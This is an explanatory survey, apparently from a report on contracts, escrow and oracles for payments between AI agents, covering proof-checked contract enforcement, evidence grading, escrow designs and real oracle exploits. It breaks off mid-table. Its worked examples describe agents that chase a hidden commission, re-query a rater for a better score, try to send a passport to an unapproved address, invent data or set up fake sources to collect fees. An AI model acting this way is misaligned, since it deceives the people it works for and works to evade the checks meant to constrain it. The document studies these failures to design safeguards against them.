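In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three hotel nights and a visa. The clauses limit spending to 2,000 euros, allow only the consulate to receive the passport, and require any hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. An AI model with a fixed prompt, which both sides chose at signing, rates the hotels. The Airlock holds the agency's 300-euro fee.

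The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, but the Airlock has recorded the first answer and returns the same 5. The agent then books a hotel with an 8. Later an email tells it to send the passport to a strange address, and it tries to do so. This fails because the address is not on the approved list. The Airlock checks only that list and cannot recognise a scam or a hidden motive.

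The same procedure controls payment. If the agent claims its fee before the visa arrives, it can't prove the goal and gets nothing. Once the family has the hotel bookings and the visa, the proof succeeds and the Airlock pays the 300 euros without asking the family, so the family can't take the holiday and refuse to pay. Between the agent's actions, the Airlock runs a control routine that checks the time. If waiting longer might leave too little time to close the contract by the deadline, 30 days after signing, the routine ends the contract and refunds the escrow. A visa refusal also triggers a refund.

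Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from start to finish whatever the agent does, that payment begins only when the goal holds, and that either payment or termination begins by the deadline. The theorems don't guarantee that a payment service will complete a transfer once the Airlock has started it. They also don't guarantee that an honest agent gets paid, since the agent may fail to find a valid proof in time.

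The guarantees depend on seven assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's intentions. Five are about the machinery:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The tools' models cover every change that can occur.
- The control routine starts the contract in a permitted situation and keeps it there.
- The Airlock runs as specified.
- The agent has no other channel to the outside.

Both parties use remote attestation to confirm which version of the Airlock is running, so they may still have to trust a chip manufacturer.

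The other two assumptions, which are the hardest to establish, connect the Airlock's records to the world. "Fidelity" means the records stay true. Suppose that, in the booking tool's model, the hotel never charges more than the agreed amount. If the hotel adds a fee anyway, every proof is still valid, but the family is over budget. Similarly, a digital signature on a booking confirmation shows who sent it, but not that the room will be available. "Adequacy" means following the clauses gives the parties the protection they wanted. A contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match. The agent could then book them for different dates, prove that it had met every term, and collect its fee.

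Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised the theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They have not yet tested whether people can write adequate contracts, how often agents find the proofs they need, or how many resources the whole process takes. They expect reusable tool descriptions and contract templates to reduce many proofs to simple arithmetic. That seems plausible for budgets and lists of approved recipients, but less so for contracts with many uncertain outcomes.

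### Grading the evidence

Most jobs will come with evidence of widely varying quality. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a settlement protocol that sorts evidence into six grades. The table applies these grades to the price job.

| Grade | Source of the evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The provider's own statement | A log of 1,000 lookups |
| Signed | The same, with the provider's digital signature | The log, signed |
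| Witness | A third party who was present | Another agent that watched the lookups |
| Receipt | An outside system with no stake in the job | A quote that the supplier's system signed |
| Attestation | A trusted execution environment | A signed record of which program fetched the pages |
| Proof | A cryptographic or formal proof | Proof that the file passes the row test |

The grades rise from top to bottom, except that witnesses and receipts are not ranked against each other, because they establish different things. Evidence that passes through several steps gets the grade of the weakest step. For example, if a provider copies an attested record into an unsigned log, the log counts as a self-report.

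The parties choose a minimum grade for evidence, or floor, when they sign. Several evaluators then examine the evidence, and each must list the items it relied on. An evaluator that relied on even one item below the floor gets no vote. If an evaluator used a witness and a receipt, its verdict gets only the "signed" grade, the highest grade below both. The protocol also calls for more evaluators, longer delays and larger deposits for riskier jobs, though each platform sets its own thresholds.

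The main formal result is a soundness property, which the paper writes as

Emit(S) ⇒ cls(B) ⪰ φ

Here S is an instruction to move money, B is the evidence behind it, cls(B) is the grade of that evidence and φ is the agreed minimum grade. In words, if the protocol issues an instruction to move a material sum, the evidence behind it meets the minimum grade. The proof takes a few lines because the protocol, by definition, blocks any instruction that fails this condition, as de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge.

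The property limits what kind of evidence can move money. It doesn't guarantee that the evidence is true or that the evaluators interpreted it correctly. A compromised chip can produce false attestation-grade evidence, and the protocol will accept it. If an evaluator lies about which items it used, even the limited guarantee fails. The paper suggests rotating evaluators and auditing their lists to discourage this.

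A high grade also doesn't make evidence relevant. A cryptographic proof that the file has 1,000 rows is at the top of the scale and a supplier's signed quote is two grades lower, but the quote is much better evidence of the price. A floor at "attestation" would exclude the quotes and admit the proof of the row count. The format lets the parties avoid this by listing exactly what evidence they require for each term, but then they need to know in advance what would convince them.

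### What these methods can settle in the price job

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running it again | The file passes the agreed test | Where the prices came from, since a new lookup may find new prices |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A named model produced the rows from a given text | Whether that text came from the suppliers |
| Attested hardware | A known program fetched the pages and wrote the file | Whether the pages were right and the chip was intact |
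| Challenges | Nobody proved an error before the deadline | Whether anybody looked |
| Proof-Carrying Contracts | Every row matches a response that the lookup tool recorded | Whether the tool's description is true and the response was right |

The first two methods check only what happened to the data after the provider had it. A provider could type 1,000 invented prices into a text file, have a model arrange them in a table, and prove that the model did so correctly. Song says explicitly that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that information from outside tools is true.

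Attested hardware and Proof-Carrying Contracts can improve on auditing a sample by making part of the provider's conduct verifiable, if the lookups happen inside the protected program. The program contacts each supplier's server over an authenticated connection and records the reply and the time. The provider can then be paid only if it does the lookups, so inventing prices no longer saves it 55 dollars. But most of the benefit comes from the recording, and a short attested program that fetched the 1,000 pages would do nearly as well as a full Proof-Carrying Contract. The proofs become more useful when the agent has choices to make, such as which data services to pay for within a fixed budget. Neither approach works for suppliers that give prices only by telephone.

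Sun and colleagues state that a proof of execution shows that the work conforms only if the statement it proves includes the acceptance condition the parties agreed on. The condition must also capture what the client wanted. Suppose the client needs the prices to plan a large order. The program visits all 1,000 pages, every row matches its page, and the file arrives on Thursday. But the suppliers publish list prices and give large buyers a 20 percent discount. The provider has passed the test honestly, and the client still has the wrong prices for its order.

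## Escrow and who may release the money

Even if both agents agree on what a good file looks like, one of them still has to hand over the file or the money first. *Fair Exchange* (Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, 2003) defines a fair procedure by three guarantees. If both parties follow the procedure and both items match their descriptions, each party receives the other's item. The procedure always ends for a party that follows it, either in success or in an abort. A party that follows it also loses nothing of value if the other cheats.

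Two parties can't achieve this alone. Pagnia and colleagues credit the argument for this to Even and Yacobi (1980). An exchange is a series of one-way messages, so one party must be the first to have everything it needs, and it can stop there. Encrypting the file doesn't help, because the parties then have to exchange the key for the money. Pagnia and Gärtner (1999) proved a related result that involves no cheating. Torabi Dashti and Mauw explain in a survey, also called *Fair Exchange*, that this result applies when messages can take any length of time and a party might crash. An agent waiting for a reply can't tell a crashed partner from a slow one, so it never knows when it can safely give up.

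A trusted third party solves the problem by collecting an item from each side and forwarding them only if both match their descriptions. Pagnia and colleagues note that the third party has to be trustworthy and available, and that one party can handle the exchange while another checks the items. Blockchain escrow divides the work this way. The smart contract holds the money under public rules and keeps running as long as the blockchain does, but the agents still have to trust an evaluator to respond and to judge honestly.

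The client can also use the check to cheat. Pagnia and colleagues warn that if the client writes the program that checks the file, the program could send the client a copy and then report a failure.

### How ERC-8183 moves the money

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, specify an escrow contract for jobs between agents. The draft builds on the procedure that Virtuals uses, and Mao and colleagues described its deployment in early 2026 as specific to that platform. The client creates a job with a description, an evaluator and an expiry time, and names a provider then or later. The contract allows only these moves:

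| State of the job | Who can act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Client or provider sets the price, and the client pays it in | Funded |
| Open | Client cancels | Rejected |
| Funded | Provider submits a reference to its work | Submitted |
| Funded | Evaluator rejects | Rejected, with a refund to the client |
| Submitted | Evaluator approves | Completed, and the provider receives the money, minus any platform fee |
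| Submitted | Evaluator rejects | Rejected, with a refund to the client |
| Funded or Submitted, after the expiry time | Anyone, in the recommended version | Expired, with a refund to the client |

The Completed, Rejected and Expired states are final. A single expiry time covers both the work and the evaluation, so the agents in the price job would have to set it well after Friday's deadline. If the job expired on Friday at 17:00, a provider that delivered at 16:55 would leave the evaluator five minutes for its audit.

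Once the 100 dollars are in escrow, the client can't withdraw them on its own, which Crapis and colleagues present as the provider's protection. But the draft also lets the client name itself as the evaluator. The client can then take the file, reject it and collect the refund. A provider can refuse jobs where the client and evaluator share an address, but the client can easily open a second address and name it as the evaluator.

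An independent evaluator also has a lot of power. It can reject the job before the provider submits anything, and a provider that had already spent 54 dollars looking up 900 prices would lose that money. If the evaluator never responds, the client gets its money back at expiry, even if it has already received the file, and the provider cannot prevent this.

The core design allows no appeal or second attempt. If the evaluator rejects a file over one wrong row, the provider can't correct the row and resubmit the file under the same job. A developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread compared this with Alkahest, an existing escrow system with no rejected state, in which a provider can try again until the deadline. The draft also doesn't provide a way for the evaluator to split the money, so a file with 990 good rows earns either the full price or nothing.

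The client can attach another program, called a hook, that runs before and after most steps and can block them, but it can't block the refund after expiry. So if a faulty or malicious hook blocks approval, the provider loses its fee and the client gets its money back. Crapis and colleagues advise clients to audit their hooks, but the provider has at least as much reason to audit them.

The evaluator may be a smart contract, so agents can fix some of these problems themselves. They could write a contract that pays when either the client or an independent auditor approves. Someone in the discussion thread asked why the client can't release the money itself, which would be faster when nobody disagrees. A client that can approve but not reject poses no danger to the provider. Unless the parties write a contract like the one above, though, the draft lets the client approve only if it can also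 reject.

### Tests with a faulty evaluator

In the fingerprint experiment on this escrow, Sun and colleagues staged seven cases before expiry for each of four jobs. In three cases the work was faulty because of a wrong fingerprint, a mismatched input or a replaced submission. In the other four cases the work was correct, and the evaluator approved it, tried to approve it twice, rejected it or stayed silent. Three more cases per job covered approval after expiry.

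| Who can trigger payment | Faulty work paid | Correct work paid | Paid after expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's address, with no check | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| The evaluator, through a program that recomputes the fingerprint | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| The evaluator or the provider, through the same program | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

With the program, the evaluator could no longer approve faulty work or reject correct work, but it could still block payment by declining to run the program. Sun and colleagues constructed these cases and chose how often the evaluator failed, so the fractions aren't estimates of failure rates in real markets.

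The last column shows a race condition in the unmodified escrow, which allows approval after the expiry time as long as nobody has claimed the refund. Whether the provider or the client gets the money then depends on whose transaction the blockchain processes first. The two versions with the program require approval before expiry.

Correct work can also go unpaid because of formatting errors. Sun and colleagues had eight AI models compute fingerprints in 64 attempts. Every attempt produced the right fingerprint, but nine of the final answers broke the required format. Under a strict reading, the escrow paid for only 55, even when the provider could call the check. A more tolerant reading that ignored surrounding text recovered all nine.

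An evaluator may also fail to give a verdict by accident. When Sun and colleagues used AI models to evaluate 120 written answers, one model gave no usable verdict on 39 of them, in 38 cases because it reached its output limit. The escrow held those payments until expiry and then refunded the client.

A backup route to payment has to cover defective approvals as well as silence. In a simulated sorting job, Sun and colleagues let the provider call the check after the evaluator rejected the work or stayed silent, but not after a defective approval, such as one that had expired or named the wrong task. Five of the 11 cases with correct work still ended without a usable approval. It would be safer to let the provider call the check whenever it has no valid approval.

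In the price job, the provider could call a program that counts the rows. But a person or a model has to judge whether the provider looked up the prices, and the contract needs a rule for what happens if the judge doesn't answer.

### Who loses when nobody responds

An escrow can instead pay the provider unless the client objects within a set period (the dispute window). A participant in the ERC-8183 thread argued for making payment the default because disputes should be rare in a healthy market. Calling in a third party only when something goes wrong is an older idea than blockchains. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed such a protocol for exchanging digital signatures, in which either party can force the exchange to end promptly and fairly without the other's help.

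*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) describes an escrow contract for goods and services that no program can check. The contract assumes that the client has received the goods unless the client objects. To object, the client must put up a wager. If the provider doesn't respond with an equal wager, the client gets back its payment and its wager. If the provider does respond, both sides submit evidence and an arbiter picks a winner. The winner recovers its wager and takes the money in escrow, while the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

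In this contract, silence counts against the party whose turn it is to act. Under ERC-8183, the provider bears the loss if the evaluator does not respond, even though the provider cannot make the evaluator do so.

The wager has to be large enough to discourage false claims and small enough that an honest party will defend itself. Let γ be the probability that the arbiter picks the wrong party. A provider that invented its prices and contests the client's objection wins 100 dollars with probability γ and otherwise loses λ. An honest provider wins 100 dollars with probability 1 − γ and loses λ with probability γ. The first should give up and the second should fight, which requires

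100γ/(1 − γ) < λ < 100(1 − γ)/γ

If the arbiter errs 10 percent of the time, any wager between about 11 and 900 dollars works. At 40 percent, the range shrinks to between 67 and 150 dollars. A wager above the lower limit also deters a client from disputing a good file to get it for free. If the arbiter's error rate γ is less than one half, a wager equal to the price is always within the range. Schwartzbach proves that no wager works otherwise.

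But an arbiter that is right slightly more than half the time provides little protection. If it errs 49 percent of the time and the wager is 100 dollars, a cheating provider that contests the objection does only 2 dollars worse on average than one that gives up. The arbiter may be no more accurate than that if the dispute is about whether the provider looked up its prices and the evidence is an easily forged log.

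A dispute window also protects only clients that check what they bought. If the client's agent crashes and stays down over the weekend, the provider gets its 100 dollars even if it made up the contents of the file.

Paying in instalments reduces the amount at risk. The Machine Payments Protocol supports something similar for services that charge by use. Mao and colleagues describe sessions in which a client puts money in escrow once and then signs small vouchers as it uses the service. For the price job, the agents could divide the file into ten lots of 100 rows, at 10 dollars each. A client that pays for each lot in advance could then lose at most 10 dollars before it can stop.

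Suppose the client always notices an invented lot and then stops buying. A lot costs 6 dollars to do honestly and 50 cents to invent, so inventing one saves the provider 5.50 dollars but ends the sales. The provider therefore does the first nine lots honestly but invents the tenth, when it has no more sales to lose. A client that foresees this would buy only nine lots, but then the provider would invent the ninth. The arrangement is more stable if the provider doesn't know which lot will be the last, or hopes for more work afterwards.

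Instalments don't make the prices easier to check, and some jobs are hard to divide. Half of a computer program, for example, may be worth nothing. In ERC-8183, approval releases the whole escrow, so agents using instalments would need a separate job for each one or a hook that handles them.

### Deposits that both sides can lose

Torabi Dashti and Mauw describe a passenger who tears a 100-euro note in half and gives one half to the taxi driver at the start of the ride. The driver has to finish the ride to get the other half. The passenger gains nothing by keeping that half, but a malicious passenger still could. Double-deposit escrow works on a similar principle, with both sides putting money at risk.

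The escrow contract in *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) requires the buyer and seller to each lock up twice the price. In the price job, the client and the provider would each deposit 200 dollars, and 100 of the client's dollars would be the payment. If the client confirms delivery, it gets 100 dollars back and the provider gets 300. If the client never confirms, all 400 dollars stay locked. The table shows each side's overall gain or loss, assuming as before that a good file is worth 150 dollars to the client and an invented one is worth 20.

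| | Client confirms | Client never confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Real prices | Client +50, provider +40 | Client −50, provider −260 |
| Invented prices | Client −80, provider +95 | Client −180, provider −205 |

The client is 100 dollars better off if it confirms, whether the prices are real or invented. A provider that expects the client to act in its own interest will therefore invent the prices and earn 95 dollars. The client would foresee this and not take part. The deposits deter cheating only if the provider believes the client would give up 100 dollars to punish it.

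A client that has received a good file could try to extort the provider by demanding a side payment of 150 dollars and threatening never to confirm. Paying would cost the provider less than the 300 dollars it would lose if the client carried out the threat. But if the provider refuses, a self-interested client will still confirm to recover its own 100 dollars. The extortion threat is therefore no more credible than the threat to punish a provider for an invented file. A client stubborn enough to make the threat of punishment believable can also extort a provider that delivered a good file.

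The objection is stronger if the two sides bargain. Once the provider has delivered, they share 400 dollars if they agree and get nothing if they don't. If they split this equally, each ends up with 200 dollars, so the provider pays the client 100 dollars to confirm. The client gets its file for free, and an honest provider loses the 60 dollars it spent on lookups. The split would be the same for an invented file, since they are bargaining only over the locked money.

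Changing the deposits can remove this side payment. With an equal split, the side payment is half the amount by which the provider's payout on confirmation exceeds the client's refund. If the client locks 400 dollars, including the price, and the provider still locks 200, each would receive 300 dollars on confirmation and neither could demand more. But the client then has to tie up four times the price, and a provider that invents its prices still gets paid.

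Software might make threats easier to believe, because a principal could publish its agent's code to prove that the agent will never confirm a file it considers invented. But the provider would still have to trust the agent's assessment of the file, and another principal could just as easily publish code that always demands a side payment.

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, strengthen the double deposit by letting the contract check the goods. The seller publishes the product's fingerprint, both sides pay deposits, and the buyer also pays the price into the contract. The seller then sends the product in a signed, encrypted message. A buyer that receives the wrong product can forward this message to the contract, which decrypts it and compares the product's fingerprint with the published one. If they differ, the buyer recovers its payment and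 deposit, and the seller loses its own deposit. If they match, the seller gets the price and the buyer forfeits its deposit for a false complaint.

The buyer now has a reason to complain about a bad product and accept a good one. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari show that if both parties are rational, the only outcome is an honest exchange, however small the deposits. They contrast this with BitHalo, an earlier system that releases the deposits only if both parties confirm and has no other way to resolve a dispute. Under their own rules, both sides can still lose if the buyer stays silent or submits a garbled message, so the buyer still has some means of extortion. They acknowledge that the analysis doesn't cover parties that will accept a loss to harm the other side.

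This protocol suits goods that already exist, such as a published dataset. In the price job, nobody can know the correct file's fingerprint when the agents sign, because the provider hasn't yet made the file.

### Tying payment to delivery

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A402*, use attested hardware to exchange newly produced results for money. The client puts funds into a payment channel, an arrangement in which the parties update their balances privately and use the blockchain mainly to open and close it. A program called a vault manages the channel for the client and runs in a trusted execution environment. Each request then takes four steps:

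1. The vault sets aside the price and sends the request to the provider.
2. The provider runs the service in its own trusted execution environment. The protected program picks a secret number t, encrypts the result with it, and returns the encrypted result with an incomplete signature that only t can complete.
3. The vault checks the incomplete signature and signs a payment that the provider can't finalise without using t.
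4. The provider reveals t. The vault decrypts the result, passes it to the client and credits the payment.

If the vault stops responding at the last step, the provider can collect its money through the blockchain, but it has to publish the completed signature to do so. Anyone who also has the incomplete signature can calculate t from the two, so collecting the payment always reveals the key to the result.

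The protected hardware and the blockchain together act as a third party, so this is consistent with the proof that two parties can't exchange fairly on their own. Li and colleagues assume the hardware is secure. A provider that broke into its own chip could encrypt garbage and collect payment for it.

The prototype answered requests in 0.34 to 0.37 seconds on average, including a fixed 0.2-second delay in place of a real service. The test therefore measured the time taken by the payment procedure, not whether any provider did useful work. At the Ethereum prices Li and colleagues assumed, opening and closing a channel cost $3.35, compared with about $95 for 100 separate x402 payments. The dollar saving would be much smaller on a cheaper network such as Base.

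The guarantee of fairness also does not cover the provider's costs. If the exchange breaks down before the vault signs the payment, the client keeps its money and the provider keeps its result. That is fair when the provider can sell the result to someone else. But a provider that spent 60 dollars on a price list for one client may have no other buyer and lose that money.

The vault pays while the result is still encrypted, so the client can't inspect the file first and has to rely on the program that produced it. Sun and colleagues point out that A402's guarantee depends on which program the parties chose. If that program copied prices from outdated supplier pages, the provider would still collect its 100 dollars.

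## Data feeds and how their sources are corrupted

Smart contracts need oracles to report facts from outside the blockchain. The computers that maintain a blockchain agree on its contents because each can repeat every calculation from the shared ledger and get the same result. They can all confirm, for example, that a client locked up 100 dollars on Tuesday. But if each of them opened a supplier's website, they would do so at slightly different moments, might see different pages, and couldn't settle the difference by calculation. The contract instead accepts the oracle's message from an address that the contract's author chose in advance. A contract about the outside world is therefore only as reliable as whoever reports to it, which is known as the oracle problem.

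When many contracts need the same number, such as an exchange rate, the usual oracle is a data feed, which publishes a fresh value at intervals. Lending platforms use feeds to value the tokens that borrowers put up as collateral. If a feed overstates a token's price, a borrower can borrow far more than the token is worth and never repay the loan. Betting platforms also settle some bets on a published number, such as a city's highest temperature that day.

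### From the source to the contract

A typical feed works in five steps, and each can fail in its own way.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An exchange, a company or a sensor produces a number | The number is wrong, or someone has manipulated what it measures |
| Reporters | Several operators each fetch the number and sign it | An operator lies, goes offline or reads a corrupted copy |
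| Aggregation | A program takes the median of the reports | Too few reports remain, or they all come from one source |
| Publication | The feed writes the result to the blockchain | The update is late or contains a mistake |
| Use | The contract reads the number and acts on it | The contract uses the wrong units or an old value |

The median protects against a minority of bad reports. Suppose five reporters look up a price of $14.20 and send 14.10, 14.20, 14.20, 14.25 and 14,200. The median is 14.20, while the mean is about 2,851. As long as fewer than half of the reports are wrong, the median stays within the range of the correct ones. With only two reports, however, the median equals the mean.

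This happened in June 2019 at Synthetix, a platform for trading tokens that track currencies and commodities. One of its commercial data sources began reporting the Korean won at 1,000 times its real value. The platform's oracle normally discarded such outliers, but an earlier outage, which the monitoring had missed, had left only two sources for the won. The oracle averaged them and published the result. The list of sources was secret, as samczsun notes in *So you want to use a price oracle*, so traders could not see that only two were left. A trading bot made more than $1 billion in paper profit in less than an hour. The platform survived because its chief technology officer then stopped the oracle, which froze all trading, and the bot's owner agreed to reverse the trades in return for a reward.

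A network with many reporters can still publish a wrong number. Synthetix's *Update on XAG pricing incident* attributes a wrong silver price from Chainlink, a large operator of such networks, to human error. In November 2025, a Chainlink feed valued one wrsETH token at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*, an attacker was using the error to borrow from the lending platform Moonwell within 30 seconds.

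Moonwell lost money again in February 2026, this time because of an error in the last step of calculating a price. To get the dollar price of a token called cbETH, the platform should have multiplied the token's price in ether, about 1.12, by the dollar price of ether. Bondarev (2026) explains in *Oracle Bug Wipes $1.78M From Moonwell Lending Platform* that a new configuration left out the multiplication. The exchange rate was correct, but the platform used it as the dollar price. It valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12, and trading bots quickly took advantage.

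### A false report that emptied an escrow

A far larger loss came from a report about another blockchain. KelpDAO issues the token rsETH and runs a bridge that lets people use it on several blockchains. The bridge's contract on Ethereum holds tokens in escrow and releases them when a valid message arrives from another chain. Ethereum can't read other blockchains, so a verifier has to confirm each message. KelpDAO relied on a single verifier, run by LayerZero, the company behind the messaging system.

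LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to 6 March 2026, when attackers tricked one of the company's developers and gained access to the servers from which the verifier read blockchain records. OpenZeppelin, a security firm, describes how the attackers replaced the software on two servers so that they sent false data to the verifier and true data to everyone else, including LayerZero's own monitoring. The attackers also flooded the servers they couldn't compromise with traffic, which left the verifier with only the two corrupted ones. On 18 April the contract released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. As Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) points out, the contract worked as its designers intended, and the attackers used no bug in it.

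LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the next day, blamed KelpDAO's choice of a single verifier. About three weeks later, LayerZero apologised and admitted fault over that setup, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*. ForkLog cites an estimate that about 47 percent of LayerZero applications had a similar setup. A second verifier would have helped only if it had read from different servers, because adding reporters gives no extra protection when they all query the same compromised machine.

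### True reports of a manipulated market

A feed can also accurately report a price from a market that someone is manipulating, as Chainlink warns. Adding more honest reporters doesn't help, because they will all confirm the manipulated price.

The Block's *A post-mortem* (2020) reconstructs how, in December 2019, someone repeatedly distorted the price of a token called MKR on the exchange Uniswap and extracted about $26,000 from Synthetix. With a flash loan, an attacker with little money of its own can borrow a large sum, push up a price on a small exchange, profit from a contract that uses that price, and repay the loan, all in one transaction. Chainlink's *Understanding Economic Exploits in DeFi* describes the general method. Attackers used flash loans against the lending platform bZx in February 2020.

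The lending pool YieldBlox lost more than $10 million on 22 February 2026 because of a market in which almost nobody traded. Protos' *YieldBlox lending pool hit by $10M hack on Stellar* reports that the market for the token USTRY had an hourly volume of less than one dollar after its only market maker withdrew. The attacker made a trade at nearly 100 times the usual price. The pool's feed, Reflector, used a volume-weighted average, which multiplies each price pᵢ by the volume traded at that price, vᵢ, and divides by the total volume:

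average = Σ pᵢvᵢ / Σ vᵢ

When the window contains only one trade, the formula returns that trade's price. Halborn, a security firm, found that the attacker's trade was the only one. The pool then accepted the overpriced tokens as collateral. Reflector insisted that its prices were correct, which is defensible because the trade did take place at that price. BlockSec's *YieldBlox DAO Incident on Stellar* (2026) blames the pool's operator for relying on such a feed.

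Whether a report was false also mattered in a criminal case. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of MNGO, the token of the lending platform Mango Markets, then borrowed about $110 million against his inflated holdings. A jury convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud in 2024. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* recounts that the judge threw out the commodities convictions the following year and acquitted him of wire fraud. The judge reasoned that Mango's software had measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg hadn't made a false representation. The platform also had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that pressing a button marked "borrow" created a duty to repay.

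Prosecutors appealed, arguing in a brief filed that December that the word "borrow" plainly implies repayment and that Mango's user guide set out what borrowers owed. The acquittal also doesn't make manipulation lawful in general. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged the alleged manipulation on other exchanges by its effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango's software allowed. An easy precaution for agents is to write down the software's unstated assumptions, including a ban on interfering with the source.

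### Tampering with the thing measured

Physical measurements have the same weakness. Until April 2026, Polymarket settled bets on the daily high in Paris with readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On 15 April the temperature there peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall. The reading then jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The station had recorded a similar evening spike on 6 April. Bets on those two days totaled about $1.4 million.

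NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 bet, and that no other station in the area recorded the spike. Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a police complaint for tampering. It told DL News that it based the complaint on physical findings on one of its instruments and an analysis of the data. The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. The popular theory that someone used a hairdryer or a lighter comes from online forums.

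The bet was easy to attack this way because it used the daily maximum, which one brief spike can determine. A 5-degree error lasting half an hour would raise a 24-hour average by only about 0.1 degrees.

Other contracts depended on the same thermometer. Ruben Hallali, one of the meteorologists who reported the anomaly, runs a firm that certifies insurance policies there, which pay out automatically when the weather meets a set condition. Even if a policy is too small to justify tampering with the sensor, a stranger with a large bet on its readings might do so. The incentive to tamper depends on the total that an attacker can win from every contract that uses the source, and a smart contract has no way to calculate that total.

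People can also change the event itself, or the document that describes it. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist's claim that Polymarket users pressured him to alter a story about missile strikes. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports fears that bets on drug trials and flight cancellations could encourage people to interfere with the trials or get flights cancelled. In such cases the measurement would be accurate, but the person who caused the result would collect the winnings.

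### What the defences leave open

Using several sources helps if they are independent and measure the same thing. A comparison with nearby stations exposed the Paris spike, but a contract can't simply average their readings, because temperature varies from place to place. On 19 April Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget Airport, whose thermometer is also vulnerable. On 14 August Kalshi began settling its market on New York's daily high with data from The Weather Company instead of the National Weather Service. Gil notes that The Weather Company also publishes Kalshi's odds and may earn a fee when its readers open Kalshi accounts. It therefore has an interest in busy betting markets, though not in any particular temperature.

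Time averages make a brief manipulation less effective. If an attacker holds a price at k times its true value for a share s of the averaging window, the average is

1 + s(k − 1)

times the true value. Doubling a price for one minute in an hour raises the average by 1.7 percent. In August 2026, as Carter (2026) reports in *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation*, Polymarket adopted time-weighted averages for bets on seven cryptocurrencies. That should work well for busy markets, where an attacker has to keep spending money to hold a false price against everyone who trades on it. In a market as empty as USTRY's, a false price may stand until somebody else turns up to trade. A large enough spike can also overwhelm the average. A price 100 times too high for one minute makes the hourly average 2.65 times too high.

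A sensor can sign its readings with a secret key, which proves which device produced a reading and that nobody changed it afterwards. But if someone warmed the air around the Paris thermometer, the false readings would still have carried valid signatures.

A delay before payment gives people time to notice an error. Lending platforms can't wait long, because an old price becomes wrong when the market moves. In the price job, a day's delay would do the provider almost no harm. But as with a dispute window, the delay helps only if somebody checks the data and can stop the payment.

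### When a party controls the only source

Flash loans matter little for a job like the price file, which doesn't depend on a live market. The other failures still apply and are often worse, because each fact may have only one source, and one of the parties may control it.

The acceptance test for the price job required a supplier in each row but didn't specify which suppliers counted. A provider could build a website for a fictitious supplier, fill it with invented prices and look them up there. An attested program would correctly record that it had fetched every page. If the site cost 200 dollars to build and each fake job earned 55 dollars more than an honest one, the provider would recover the cost after four jobs. The client can prevent this by naming the suppliers before signing.

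Even a real supplier's website can show different visitors different prices. The servers in the KelpDAO attack gave the verifier different data from other clients, and a website could do the same to an evaluator that always connects from a known address. An evaluator should check prices from addresses that the website can't recognise. Hiring several evaluators guards against a dishonest or careless one, but if they all read the same altered page, they will report the same wrong price.

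An everyday version of the Moonwell mistake is a program reading a price per box as a price per item. Agents can avoid some of these errors by specifying the unit, currency and tax treatment in their terms. They can't anticipate every ambiguity, and Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that programmed feeds can't settle questions that call for interpreting rules or evidence. If a supplier lists a price as "from $14.20", someone has to decide whether $14.20 applies to the client's order. Some oracles put such disputes to a vote.

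## Oracles that decide by vote

An oracle that decides by vote pays the voters who agree with the majority. It has no correct answer to check the votes against, so the payments alone have to make honest voting worthwhile.

The idea came from *SchellingCoin*, by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2014). It describes two prisoners in separate rooms who are given the same list of eight numbers and go free only if they pick the same one. Seven of the numbers look arbitrary and the eighth is 100,000. Most people choose 100,000 because they expect the other prisoner to choose it. An answer that stands out in this way is called a focal point, or Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Buterin argued that when strangers answer a factual question separately, the truth is probably the strongest focal point, because liars would first have to agree on a lie.

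In SchellingCoin, each voter publishes a hash of its answer and reveals the answer only in the next round, so voters can't copy each other. The contract then sorts the answers and pays every voter whose answer falls in the middle half. For a yes-or-no question, paying the majority is enough.

### A bribe that never falls due

Suppose 11 voters have to decide whether the provider in the price job invented its prices, which it did. Each voter who sides with the majority earns $1, and the others earn nothing. The provider puts money into a smart contract that will pay $1.01 to anyone who votes "real", but only if the majority votes "invented".

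| A voter's choice | Most others vote "invented" | Most others vote "real" |
|---|---|---|
| "Invented" (true) | $1 | $0 |
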